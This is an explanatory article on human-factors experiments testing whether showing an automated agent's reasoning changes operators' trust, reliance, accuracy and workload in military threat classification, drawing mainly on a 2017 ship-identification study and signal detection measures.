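# How explanations of an automated agent's reasoning affect trust and performance in threat classification experiments

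## Threat classification with an automated agent

Threat classification means deciding, from sensor readings and context, whether an object or event, such as a ship, an aircraft, a person or a burst of network traffic, is a threat, and of what kind. Software can suggest an answer, but in military settings a human operator usually makes the final decision. Experimental psychologists study how operators use software that is sometimes wrong, and in particular whether they decide better, trust the software more or work harder when they also see the reasons for its advice.

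### A ship on a radar display

Suppose a naval operator off the coast of Australia clicks on a track, the symbol that marks one detected object on the radar display. The vessel is circling at four knots outside the shipping lane. Footage from an uninhabited aircraft shows heavy machinery on deck of a kind that merchant ships do not carry. The aircraft's electronic support sensor, which detects radar and radio emissions, has picked up nothing. An automated agent, software that recommends a classification, combines these readings and suggests "suspect". Elsewhere on the screen, the vessel's own broadcast identifies it as a cable-repair ship, which would explain both the circling and the machinery. The operator can accept the agent's recommendation or overrule it and submit "neutral" or "friendly".

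*Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (Chan, 2017) tested 27 staff of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, civilians with little or no experience of identifying ships. They classified twenty scored tracks under each of three displays, with advice from an automated agent. Chan scripted the advice so that in each set it was right on fourteen tracks and wrong on six. All six errors arose because the agent used only the aircraft's sensors and had no access to the ship's own radar or to the Automatic Identification System, in which vessels broadcast their type, name and speed. Chan chose a reliability of 70 per cent partly because earlier work by Wickens and Dixon had found that people using a less reliable aid did worse than people with no aid. Because the agent was scripted, the results are evidence about people and do not show how well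 any current system classifies ships.

Those six tracks also show why a person sits at the screen, because the operator can see something that the agent cannot. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, judged the agents of the time less flexible than people at understanding human intentions and ethical responsibilities. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) gives the complexity and danger of combat as reasons for leaving final authority with a human. But armed forces also want one operator to supervise several uninhabited vehicles, as Bhaskara notes. That operator cannot redo the agent's work on every track, and the agent would be of little use if there were time to do so.

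So the operator has to be selective, and can go wrong by accepting bad advice or by overruling good advice. Accept "suspect" for the cable ship, and a boarding party goes out for nothing. Accept "neutral" for a hostile vessel, and nobody goes out at all. Overruling a correct recommendation can lead to either of these outcomes, and it also throws away whatever the agent was there to provide. (With three labels on offer there is a further way to fail, which is to reject a wrong "suspect" and then pick the wrong one of the remaining two.)

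Both mistakes have also occurred outside the laboratory. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, cites pilots who trusted an autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. It also cites the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. As an example of the opposite mistake, the review cites operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers, so the mills lost much of the benefit of automation.

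### Trust and reliance

Lee and See centre their account of such failures on trust, which they define as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is a behaviour: what the operator does with the agent's advice. The distinction draws on a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Because trust is an attitude, many other factors can affect whether it leads to reliance. An operator may trust an automated system but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it is worth. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance.

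In the ship case, an operator might have little trust in the agent and still accept "suspect" because a dozen other tracks are waiting. Chan points out that the log can also record an acceptance when an operator ignored the recommendation and reached the same label from the evidence on the screen. Experimenters therefore usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance from the log, and do not substitute one for the other.

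Calibration is the match between trust, or reliance, and how reliable the agent is. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the agent's capabilities "overtrust" and trust that falls short of them "distrust", though other writers prefer "undertrust". Both are attitudes, and each tends to produce a behavior: overtrust leads to misuse, in which people rely on automation where they should not, and undertrust leads to disuse, in which they reject automation that would have helped.

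Lee and See add two properties that a single trust score can hide. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. A person has poor resolution if they trust an agent that is right half the time about as much as one that is nearly always right. Specificity is how far trust attaches to particular parts of a system. For example, the naval operator might reasonably trust the agent's reading of speed and course but doubt its final label.

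These refinements matter because an operator's trust can be well calibrated overall even when their judgement of individual tracks is no better than chance. An operator who accepts fourteen of Chan's twenty recommendations at random matches the agent's reliability exactly, but will on average accept about four of the six wrong recommendations (0.7 × 6 = 4.2) and overrule about four of the fourteen right ones (0.3 × 14 = 4.2). Designers hope that explanations will give operators a way to tell which recommendations to doubt.

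### What a display can show

An explanation is information that the agent gives about why it reached a recommendation or how it came to behave as it does. Transparency is broader and refers to how much a display reveals of the agent's aims, reasoning, predictions and uncertainty. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) treat transparency as a quality of the interface in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, whereas Bhaskara treats it as the operator's awareness of the agent's behaviour, reliability and intention. This difference matters because an experimenter can control what the display shows but cannot ensure that participants read the reasons and understand the agent better.

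The report by Chen and colleagues introduced the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. It is based on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive the elements of a scene, comprehend what they mean together, and project what will happen next. The SAT model defines three corresponding levels of information that an agent might give about itself. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers its predictions, including the chance of success or failure and the uncertainty in the forecast.

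On Chan's simplest display, the participant saw the recommendation and a coloured marker for each of three attributes: visual identity, speed and course, and electronic support. Red stood for a possible threat, green for no threat and yellow for no information. The second display added written reasons under each attribute, and the third added a projection. The table applies that layout to the cable ship, and all its wording is invented.

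| SAT level | What the operator learns | Invented wording for the example ship |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the agent recommends, and its assessment of each attribute | Suspect. Visual identity: red. Speed and course: red. Electronic support: yellow. |
| 2 | Why | Deck machinery matches no merchant type. Circling outside the shipping lane at 4 knots. No emissions received. |
| 3 | What the agent expects, and how sure it is | Likely to stay in this area for the next hour. Chance that "suspect" is correct: 70 per cent. |

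Chan's third display left out the statement of uncertainty, which is part of level 3 in the SAT model, so "SAT level 3" does not mean quite the same thing in every experiment.

The levels also do not each depend on the one below. In Endsley's theory, people must comprehend a situation before they can project what will happen, but Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time might do well enough with the proposed action and its likely outcome, without the reasons. Chan's displays nevertheless added the levels cumulatively (1, then 1+2, then 1+2+3). This makes the results harder to interpret, because each richer display contains more text as well as a new kind of information, and either could explain a difference between two displays.

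Lyons had proposed another scheme, for robots, in 2013, which Bhaskara describes in detail. Four of its "models" concern what a robot should convey about itself. The intentional model covers the system's purpose and how it pursues it. The task model covers its present goal, progress, capabilities and tendency to make errors. The analytical model covers how it makes decisions. The environmental model covers what it senses of its surroundings, which for the ship agent might include haze that hides part of the hull. Two more models concern the human. Under the teamwork model, the human and robot should share an understanding of who is responsible for which task and how much autonomy the system has. Under the human state model, the robot should detect when its operator is tired or distressed, so that it can raise an alert or recommend taking over more of the work.

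Lyons's analytical model suits the cable ship particularly well. He argued that an operator who knows which sources a robot combines will know when to take manual control, for instance after someone has compromised its ground sensors. Similarly, an operator who knows that the agent never receives the identification broadcast knows to check it for every track, without needing an explanation of any single recommendation. The display in the table gives reasons for one recommendation at a time, so it can easily omit a fact that applies to all of them. The second half of Lyons's scheme has a counterpart in later work on the SAT model. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* extended that model to two-way transparency between human and agent.

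### Two opposed predictions

One prediction is that explanations let people judge advice on its merits. The operator reads that the agent chose "suspect" because of the machinery and the circling, checks the broadcast, and finds a harmless explanation for both. The 2018 paper on the SAT model describes a similar case in planning. An agent shows that its plan takes three constraints into account, and the operator, who knows from an intelligence report that one of them is unimportant, tells the agent to ignore it. Without the explanation, the operator might never have realised that the plan depended on that constraint.

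If this prediction is right, trust need not rise with transparency. Chen and colleagues say they do not expect it to, since an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable ought to trust it less. They want operators to accept accurate advice more often and reject inaccurate advice more often. In a 2025 theoretical paper, *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence*, Alarcon and Capiola likewise expect information about a system to calibrate trust in it, provided that the display shows an appropriate amount and users can perceive it. They also report that this is rarely tested, since by the counts they cite, fewer than 1 per cent of studies of explainable AI include interactions with users.

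The opposing prediction is that explanations overload people or persuade them. Chen and colleagues accept that having more to read should increase an operator's workload, though they think good graphics and ready-made projections can offset some of the increase. Chan cites stronger versions of the overload argument. Duggan and colleagues argued that operators under time pressure in military settings struggle to process all the information they are shown, and Helldin and colleagues argued that following an agent's reasoning may use up the time and effort the agent was meant to save. An overloaded operator may then rely more on the agent and so accept more of its mistakes. Chan notes that others expect explanations to reduce workload, because an operator who can see the agent's reasons doesn't have to work them out.

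Operators could also be persuaded by the agent's reasons to accept a wrong recommendation, even if they don't feel overworked. People tend to give more weight to evidence that fits what they already believe, and Chan suggests that operators who see the agent's full reasoning may feel they need a stronger case before they overrule it. The experiment's design makes this quite plausible. Chan built the agent so that it always accurately analyzed the information it had but sometimes made the wrong recommendation. The reasons for a wrong "suspect" could therefore be just as true as the reasons for a right one, and the operator had to notice what was missing from them to catch the error.

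The predictions differ over wrong advice. If explanations help operators judge the agent's advice, operators should accept more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. If explanations persuade, operators should accept more of both. If explanations overload operators, response times and reported workload should rise, and accuracy may suffer. An experiment in which the agent is always right cannot distinguish better judgement from persuasion. Overall accuracy cannot distinguish them either, because if the agent gives fourteen right recommendations and six wrong ones, an operator who becomes equally more likely to accept both kinds will score higher without judging any better. These studies therefore count responses to right and wrong advice separately, often using measures from signal detection theory.

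Bhaskara reviewed five early studies of related tasks, such as route planning and supervising robots, and found that information about an agent's reasoning generally improved performance. In some of the studies, however, additional information made it worse.

Experimenters comparing displays must also decide which participants see which displays. In a within-subject design, every participant uses every display, and the experimenter compares each person's results across displays. In a between-subject design, each participant uses only one display, and the experimenter compares groups. Chan's experiment was within-subject. All 27 participants used all three displays, in an order that varied from person to person.

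## How trust, reliance and accuracy are measured

Trust and workload scores come from questionnaires. Accuracy and response time, like reliance, come from the log of what participants clicked and when.

### Trust questionnaires

The most widely used trust questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), an earlier report to the US Air Force, describes the underlying work. Participants rate twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven include "The system is dependable", "I can trust the system" and "I am familiar with the system". The experimenter reverses the distrust ratings, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and averages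 all twelve ratings.

Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database (2025), a catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot interaction research, criticize how the scale was developed. Jian and colleagues tested single words for their connection with trust, but the published items are full statements, and they do not report how they turned the words into statements. The reviewers also note that the clusters of words behind the items seem to match those for trust between people. This might explain why an item like "The system is deceptive" suits a person better than a ship classifier.

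Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, found that the original scale is skewed towards positive ratings. A constant skew would cancel out when comparing one person's ratings of two displays. But if ratings of the plain display are already near the top of the scale, a better display can't raise them much.

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, using 503 completed questionnaires from six US Army studies. The items formed two related groups, the five distrust items and the rest, as Spain and colleagues had found earlier. Wording and order may partly explain this, since the distrust items are all negative and come first. The familiarity item fitted worst,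 and it is awkward for within-subject experiments because operators become more familiar with an agent over a session whatever the display shows.

Wright and colleagues rescored a threat classification experiment in which 20 participants each completed four scenarios with an agent that helped identify people as potential threats. They do not report whether the agent was scripted. In the first condition, the agent gave no reasons. In the second it gave reasons, and in the third it also showed what it had inferred from the participant's input. In the fourth, participants had to fill in missing reasons. Wright and colleagues call the overall difference between conditions on a single trust score significant, although its p-value of 0.051 is just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Trust was lower in the fourth condition than in the second or third.

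When trust and distrust were scored separately, average trust fell from 5.16 in the third condition to 4.50 in the fourth, again just missing the threshold for significance, and distrust did not change significantly. Wright and colleagues also report that transparency had no overall effect in this analysis, but that result is weak evidence about trust because it averages the trust score with the unreversed distrust score, so a fall in one offsets a rise in the other. They did find a significant interaction, meaning that the gap between trust and distrust changed across conditions. The single score already measured something close to this gap, so the split added little in this experiment. Their better argument for separate scores is that the trust items correlated in all four conditions with how reliable participants thought the agent was, while the distrust items did so in only one, though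 correlations from 20 people are imprecise.

Other researchers shorten or reword the scale. According to *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), altering the components of a validated questionnaire can easily undermine it. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, therefore tested a short version before recommending it. It keeps three items, which cover whether the participant is confident in the system, finds it reliable and can trust it. In one of their studies, 182 people read about an AI assistant for choosing a phone plan. Some read that it had previously found them a good plan, and others that it had left them stuck for six months with poor reception and too little data. Average trust was 5.05 for the good assistant and 3.45 for the bad one on the full scale, and 5.22 and 2.66 on the short scale.

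Both versions can therefore detect a large difference in trustworthiness. Adding a line of reasoning to the same ship classifier's output is a much subtler change, and McGrath and colleagues' participants only read about the systems. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) raises the further concern that surveys developed for trust in people or in automation may not capture what is specific to teams of people and autonomous agents. A null result on a trust scale in a transparency experiment is thus weak evidence that trust stayed the same, especially with 20 or 30 participants.

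Körber's 19-item trust questionnaire, reproduced in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), includes "The system works reliably" and "The system reacts unpredictably", but also "The system state was always clear to me". A display that shows more of the agent's reasoning could raise the rating on that last item almost by definition. An experimenter who averaged it with the others might therefore report more trust when participants had only noticed that the display was clearer.

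Participants usually answer these questionnaires after a block of trials, because stopping to answer twelve questions interrupts the work. The score therefore reflects the whole block and depends on their memory. It also cannot show what Lee and See call resolution, for example whether the operator trusted the agent less on the cable ship than on an ordinary freighter.

Researchers can measure trust more often during a task by asking a single question. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025), 12 participants looked for ground troops in satellite data, a task closely related to threat classification. They received advice from a simulated agent that was right 67 or 84 per cent of the time. Every 45 seconds the task paused and participants moved a slider to show how far they agreed with "I trust this autonomous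 system". The slider ratings closely matched scores on the Jian scale, which participants completed after each six-minute trial (adjusted R² = 0.72).

### Behaviour and physiological signals

The simplest behavioural measure is agreement, the share of the operator's final answers that match the agent's. As Chan pointed out, a match does not prove that the operator used the advice. Experimenters can learn more by making the evidence optional and recording who looks at it. In Rindfuss and colleagues' experiment, participants could review a classification or ignore it and spend the time on a second task. Those who reviewed it could open the satellite images and the agent's statement of its confidence, then agree or disagree. The researchers recorded how many classifications participants reviewed, how many they ignored and how long they took to decide after opening one.

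Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, used a similar measure in a simulated drone surveillance task. On each of 100 trials, 130 participants had ten seconds to keep a drifting circle on target with a joystick and to report whether any of four photographs contained a threat, meaning a person. The tracking task and the photographs were on separate displays, and participants could see only one at a time. A scripted detector announced "Danger" or "Clear", and participants could follow it without looking at the photographs or switch displays to check them.

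Participants also rated their trust after every trial, and Chung and Yang sorted them into three groups by the level and pattern of those ratings. The 25 "disbelievers", whose trust stayed very low, followed the detector without checking on 18 per cent of trials. The largest group, whose trust rose and fell steadily with the detector's successes and failures, did so on 42 per cent. The disbelievers checked more, but this did not give them a significantly better detection score, and their tracking suffered.

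Checking also depends on things other than trust, such as workload, so Chung and Yang kept behaviour out of their grouping. In an explanation experiment, checking is also ambiguous because an operator who opens the evidence less often after reading the agent's reasons may trust the agent more, or may already have found what they needed in the reasons.

Some researchers hope to estimate trust from bodily signals, without interrupting the operator. Rindfuss and colleagues recorded brain activity in two ways, along with heart signals, breathing, skin conductance and eye movements. They combined these with the behavioural log and background questionnaires in a statistical model. The model accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation in slider ratings on trials it had not been fitted to, but its predictions were worse for new participants. It used 14 background characteristics to describe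 only 12 participants, so it could have predicted ratings largely from each person's usual level of trust rather than from the bodily signals.

In *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*, Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026) used the same task but only electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Their model let estimated trust change from moment to moment, and its estimates correlated better with the slider ratings than those of two simpler models. Both teams fitted their models to participants' self-reports, so any fault in those reports carries over to the estimates. For now, these methods might show when trust changes during a task, but cannot show whether a questionnaire measures trust properly.

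### Telling right advice from wrong

To measure whether operators judge advice well, the experimenter needs to know which recommendations were correct. Each response then falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the operator accepted or rejected the recommendation and whether it was correct.

| | Agent is right | Agent is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator accepts | Correct acceptance | Wrong acceptance: the operator shares the agent's error |
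| Operator rejects | Wrong rejection: the operator discards a right answer | Correct rejection, if the operator's own answer is right |

When there are only two labels, such as "threat" and "no threat", rejecting a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer. With three or more, a participant can reject a wrong recommendation and still choose a wrong label, so the experimenter has to count those cases separately.

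Signal detection theory summarizes the table in two numbers, sensitivity and response bias. It assumes that each recommendation gives the operator an impression of how sound it is, and that right recommendations seem sounder on average than wrong ones, though the impressions overlap considerably. The operator accepts a recommendation when the impression is above some threshold. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong recommendations, in standard deviations. Response bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means the operator leans towards accepting, and a positive c means the operator leans towards rejecting.

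The formulas are:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the rate at which the operator accepts correct advice, and F is the rate for wrong advice. z converts a rate into a position on a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. An operator who accepts correct and wrong advice equally often has a d' of zero. The formulas assume that impressions of correct and wrong advice are normally distributed with the same spread. They can't be used when a rate is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite, so analysts first apply a small correction.

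(Chung and Yang also report values of d' and c, but theirs describe how well the detector tells threats from harmless scenes. In the formulas above, d' describes how well the operator tells right advice from wrong.)

In a hypothetical experiment, an operator classifies 100 tracks as "threat" or "no threat" with each of two displays, and the agent is right about 70 of them each time.

| | Plain display | Display with explanations |
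|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 59 of 70 (84%) | 67 of 70 (96%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 5 of 30 (17%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| All advice accepted | 64% | 79% |
| Correct final answers | 84% | 85% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.02 | −0.73 |

With the plain display, z(H) is 1.006 and z(F) is −0.967. The difference gives a d' of 1.97, and half the sum, with its sign reversed, gives a c of −0.02. With explanations, z(H) rises to 1.718 and z(F) to −0.253. The increases are about equal, so d' stays at 1.97 while c drops to −0.73. The explanations made the operator more willing to accept advice but no better at judging it, as the persuasion argument predicts.

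If the explanations had improved judgement instead, the operator might have accepted 65 of the 70 right recommendations and only 3 of the 30 wrong ones. Then d' would have risen to 2.75, c would have stayed close to zero at −0.09, and 92 per cent of the final answers would have been correct.

In the main example, explanations barely change accuracy because the operator gains eight tracks by accepting more right advice and loses seven by accepting more wrong advice. That balance depends on the agent's reliability, which the experimenter chose. If the operator accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates as in the table, but the agent was right on 90 per cent of tracks, explanations would raise accuracy from 84 per cent with the plain display to 92 per cent. If the agent was right on only half the tracks, explanations would lower accuracy from 84 per cent to 78 per cent. Two experimenters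 could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether explanations help, even though their operators responded to them in the same way.

An operator has reason to lean towards accepting advice from an agent that is right on 70 per cent of tracks. For an operator with a d' of 1.97 who considers both kinds of error equally bad, the best threshold is at a c of about −0.43. The operator in the example was too strict with the plain display and too lenient with explanations. Even the best threshold gives only about 86 per cent correct, so to do much better, the operator would have to get better at telling correct advice from incorrect. If accepting a wrong "no threat" label could lead to deaths, the operator should require stronger evidence before accepting that label than these calculations suggest.

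### Whether the advice changed the answer

Even a high d' does not show that the operator used the agent's advice, because the answers of someone who never read it could still match correct advice more often than incorrect advice. The experimenter can measure what the advice changed by asking for an answer before showing the recommendation and again afterwards.

The share of initial disagreements in which the operator moves to the agent's answer is the switch fraction. It counts good and bad switches alike, so researchers also use two measures of appropriate reliance, as Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, do for alerts about attacks on drones:

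- Relative AI reliance covers cases in which the operator was wrong at first and the agent was right. It is the share of those cases in which the operator switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases in which the operator was right at first and the agent was wrong. It is the share of those cases in which the operator kept the right answer.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and an ideal operator would score 1 on each. Suppose the operator in the example first answers alone, gets 75 tracks right (50 of the 70 the agent gets right and 25 of the 30 it gets wrong), and never changes an answer the agent agrees with. With the plain display, the operator switches on 9 of the 20 tracks where switching would help, a relative AI reliance of 0.45, and keeps all 25 correct answers on tracks the agent gets wrong, a relative self-reliance of 1.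 With explanations, the operator switches on 17 of the 20 (0.85) but keeps only 18 of the 25 (0.72). The switch fraction rises from 0.20 to 0.53.

These measures show directly which correct answers the operator gave up. But having to commit to an answer first may make people reluctant to change it, and in real operations the recommendation would often be on the screen from the start. The counts can also be very small. Chan's experiment had six wrong recommendations per display, so an operator who was right at first on four of them would have a relative self-reliance based on four decisions.

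### Workload and response time

Experimenters commonly measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that NASA researchers developed in the 1980s. Despite its name, it measures workload (the effort that operators experience) rather than task load (the demands that the experimenter sets). After a block of trials, participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, each from 0 to 100. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a high rating means poor performance and raises the workload score.

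In the original procedure, participants also compare these six items in all fifteen pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose an item becomes its weight. For example, an operator might rate mental demand 80 (weight 5), time pressure 70 (weight 4), effort 60 (weight 3), performance 40 (weight 2), frustration 50 (weight 1) and physical demand 10 (weight 0). The weighted score is 990 divided by 15, or 66. Many researchers skip the pairs and take a plain average, here about 52. The plain average is lower mainly because physical demand, which hardly matters at a desk, counts as much as mental demand. Either version can be used to compare displays, but a weighted score from one experiment can't be compared with a plain average from another.

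The questionnaire has some of the same limits as a trust scale. Participants answer from memory, and a single total does not show whether the effort went into reading the explanation or into deciding about the ship.

Response time, usually measured from the appearance of a recommendation to the operator's answer, is available for every track. Operators might take longer because they are reading, checking carefully or confused, and they might answer faster because the explanation saved them work or because they stopped checking. Comparing response times for right and wrong advice helps to distinguish these causes. If explanations slow operators equally on both, reading time is a likely cause. If explanations slow operators mainly on wrong advice, and operators also reject more of it, they are probably noticing a problem. If operators answer faster and accept more wrong advice, this suggests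 that they are checking less.

When each trial has a fixed length, the burden of reading or checking may not show up in response times. In Chung and Yang's experiment, it showed up in the second task, where the participants who checked the photographs most had the worst tracking scores.

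## Showing the evidence behind a classification

Suppose the agent's panel for the cable ship reads "Deck machinery matches no merchant type". That line explains the recommendation, but it also describes the ship, so an operator could use it to classify the ship without considering the agent. A line such as "This agent does not receive identification broadcasts" describes only the agent. Most experiments close to threat classification added text or graphics about the object, so when people did better, they may have understood the agent better or only known more about the object.

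### Air-combat displays

In the 1990s, researchers designed cockpit displays for air-to-air combat that combined data from several sensors and gave the pilot explanations instead of advice, to keep the pilot in charge of the decision. These explanations described the threat and had little to do with an agent's reasoning. A basic display showed a threat's type, speed and direction. Three fuller displays added where the hostile aircraft's missiles could reach and where they were likely to succeed, as text, graphics, or both.

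The researchers built the scenarios with Royal Air Force aircrew and ran two experiments. In one, a threat classification task, participants picked the most dangerous of three hostile aircraft. Participants in the low-trust condition made fewer correct decisions and felt less aware of the situation than those in the high-trust condition. Low trust had the worst effect when the explanation was text alone. In the other experiment, participants saw an explanation for a single hostile aircraft and judged whether it was correct. They missed the errors in the text explanations. Participants also remembered the hostile aircraft less well with explanations than with only the basic display, perhaps because reading took attention away from the aircraft.

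When an experimenter makes every stated reason true, as Chan did in the later ship experiment, participants never have to detect a false one. A real classifier could misread its sensors and display a false reason, and the air-combat participants' failure to spot errors suggests that people may not notice.

In *Validation of the Explanatory Concept for Decision Support in Air-to-Air Combat*, Bunting, Selcon and colleagues (1997) tested graphics of this type in a simulator where military pilots fought each other head-to-head. The task was combat, which is related to threat classification but broader. The graphics showed launch success zones, the regions in which a missile is likely to succeed. One display showed the zones of both aircraft, another showed only the enemy's, and a control display showed neither.

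Pilots attacked best with both zones on the screen, and they also understood the situation better. But they evaded best with the enemy's zone alone, so adding information did not always help. Pilots trying to escape mainly need to know where the enemy can hit, and their own zone may only have distracted them. In two further experiments, Stedmon and Selcon compared the full graphic of a launch success zone with simpler ones, including a circular version, to find out how much of the zone a pilot needs to see. They concluded that the simpler formats could be useful too.

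None of these displays proposed an answer for the pilot to accept or reject. The studies support showing people well-chosen evidence, but they don't show whether an agent that makes a recommendation should also give its reasons.

### Adding reasons to a recommendation

Helldin's 2014 dissertation, *Transparency for future semi-automated systems*, starts from the concern that automation meant to reduce people's work may instead increase the need for their involvement and expertise. In a study that year, Helldin and colleagues had fighter pilots classify objects with three displays. One gave text about the object and no automated support. Another added the software's proposed class. The third also showed graphically the sensor values behind the proposal, their uncertainty, and historical values for comparison.

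Pilots classified the most threats correctly with the fullest display and trusted the system most when using it. They reported slightly more workload with it but were no more confident in their decisions. They were slower with both displays that included a proposed class than with plain text, so at least part of the delay came with the recommendation, which gave them another opinion to weigh. The pilots expected to become faster and more accurate with longer training.

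The experiment measured how pilots used the displays, not how well software can classify aircraft. Chan reports that Helldin and colleagues acknowledged that the fullest display showed much more information than the other two. A pilot could have ignored the proposed class, read the sensor values and reached a better answer alone. To rule this out, the experimenters would have needed to test a display with the sensor values but no proposed class.

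Chan's own experiment showed the recommendation on every display and varied only the information that accompanied it. The 27 defence staff, aged 21 to 56, trained for about 45 minutes and learned after each practice track whether they had classified it correctly. They then classified vessels as friendly, neutral or suspect in three sessions of about 20 minutes, one per display, without feedback. Chan asked them to be as quick and accurate as possible, and gave them a list of suspicious behaviours and a decision tree to consult. Each session began with two extra tracks that did not count.

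The table compares the coloured markers alone with the two fuller displays. The figures are Chan's, except for the share of correct final answers, which is calculated by weighting the first two rows 70 to 30 to match the scripted agent's reliability.

| | Markers (SAT level 1) | Markers and reasons (1+2) | Markers, reasons and projections (1+2+3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 83.9% | 93.7% | 97.6% |
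| Correct rejection | 82.7% | 75.9% | 81.5% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 14.2% | 21.6% | 15.4% |
| Wrong advice rejected, but wrong label chosen | 3.1% | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| Correct final answers | 84% | 88% | 93% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.99 | 2.23 | 2.66 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.01 | −0.33 | −0.34 |
| Time for a correct acceptance | 24.8 s | 24.0 s | 27.4 s |
| Time for a correct rejection | 25.6 s | 33.1 s | 33.0 s |
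| Trust in the agent's analysis (1–7) | 4.76 | 4.98 | 5.22 |
| Trust in the agent's decisions (1–7) | 4.22 | 4.41 | 4.53 |

Correct acceptance rose significantly at each step. Correct rejection did not change significantly, so almost all of the nine-point gain in accuracy came from tracks on which the agent was right. If participants had kept the same rates with an agent that was right on half the tracks, accuracy would have been about 83, 85 and 90 per cent in the three conditions. Adding the reasons would then have raised accuracy by less than two points, compared with nearly five in the experiment.

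The figures for wrong advice are much less certain. Each participant saw only six wrong recommendations per display, so one decision changes that person's rate by 17 percentage points. When Chan added reasons, wrong acceptances rose from 14.2 to 21.6 per cent, which is less than half a track per person. Participants also varied a great deal, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points for correct rejection with the second display. Chan names the small number of wrong recommendations as a possible cause of the null result, and the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

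### Why sensitivity rose when rejections did not

With the fullest display, Chan's participants were better at telling right advice from wrong by the usual measure, d', but they caught no more of the agent's errors than with markers alone. They accepted 14 percentage points more of the right advice and only about one point more of the wrong advice. This widened the gap between the two acceptance rates, which raised d'.

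Adding reasons to the display shifted c significantly towards acceptance but did not significantly change d', which resembles the persuasion that some researchers fear. Adding projections as well raised d' significantly and did not change c. No display had projections without reasons, and the apparent difference between their effects rests partly on the noisy figures for wrong advice, so it is not safe to conclude that reasons persuade people and projections inform them.

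The size of the gain also depends on the method of calculation. Computing d' from the average acceptance rates in the table gives about 2.1, 2.3 and 3.0. Chan computed d' for each participant and then averaged, which gives 1.99, 2.23 and 2.66. The two methods differ most for the fullest display, probably because many people accepted all fourteen correct recommendations. Chan corrected such perfect rates by adding half a response to the count and one to the number of tracks. With that adjustment, even a participant who made no mistakes would score only 3.30, so the thesis may understate how much sensitivity rose.

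The same adjustment slightly distorts c. It moves a rate based on six tracks further than a rate based on fourteen, so a participant who made no mistakes would get a c of −0.18 and appear to lean towards acceptance. This could account for part of the negative bias with the two fuller displays, but probably not all of it, since the average was about −0.33.

Chan suggests that participants caught no more errors because they were reluctant to overrule an agent whose full reasoning they could see. The screen layout suggests a simpler explanation. The agent's reasons covered only what the uninhabited aircraft had found, and the facts that would expose an error were elsewhere on the display. More detail about the cable ship's machinery would help someone confirm a correct "suspect" classification, but it would not direct them to the broadcast when that classification was wrong.

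Other research suggests the asymmetry is not inevitable. Chan cites a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues on a related task, planning routes for uninhabited vehicles. People in that experiment responded better to both right and wrong advice when the agent was more transparent.

### Time, workload and trust in the ship experiment

When participants had the reasons, they took about seven seconds longer to correctly reject wrong advice, but they did not reject more of the agent's mistakes. They did not take significantly longer to accept right advice. (Chan's discussion describes those acceptances as faster, but they averaged 24.8 seconds with markers alone and 27.4 with the fullest display.) A delay on wrong advice alone suggests that participants read further when something looked wrong, or needed time to reject a plausible argument.

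The overall NASA-TLX workload score did not rise with transparency. Only one of its six scales changed significantly, with participants correctly judging that they performed better with the fuller displays. Helldin's pilots, by contrast, reported slightly higher workload. They had to interpret graphs of current and historical sensor values, whereas Chan's displays used short phrases written for civilians, so the two results may not conflict. Chan also says that a questionnaire at the end of a session may have missed extra effort on the few difficult tracks, and suggests measuring eye movements or pupil size.

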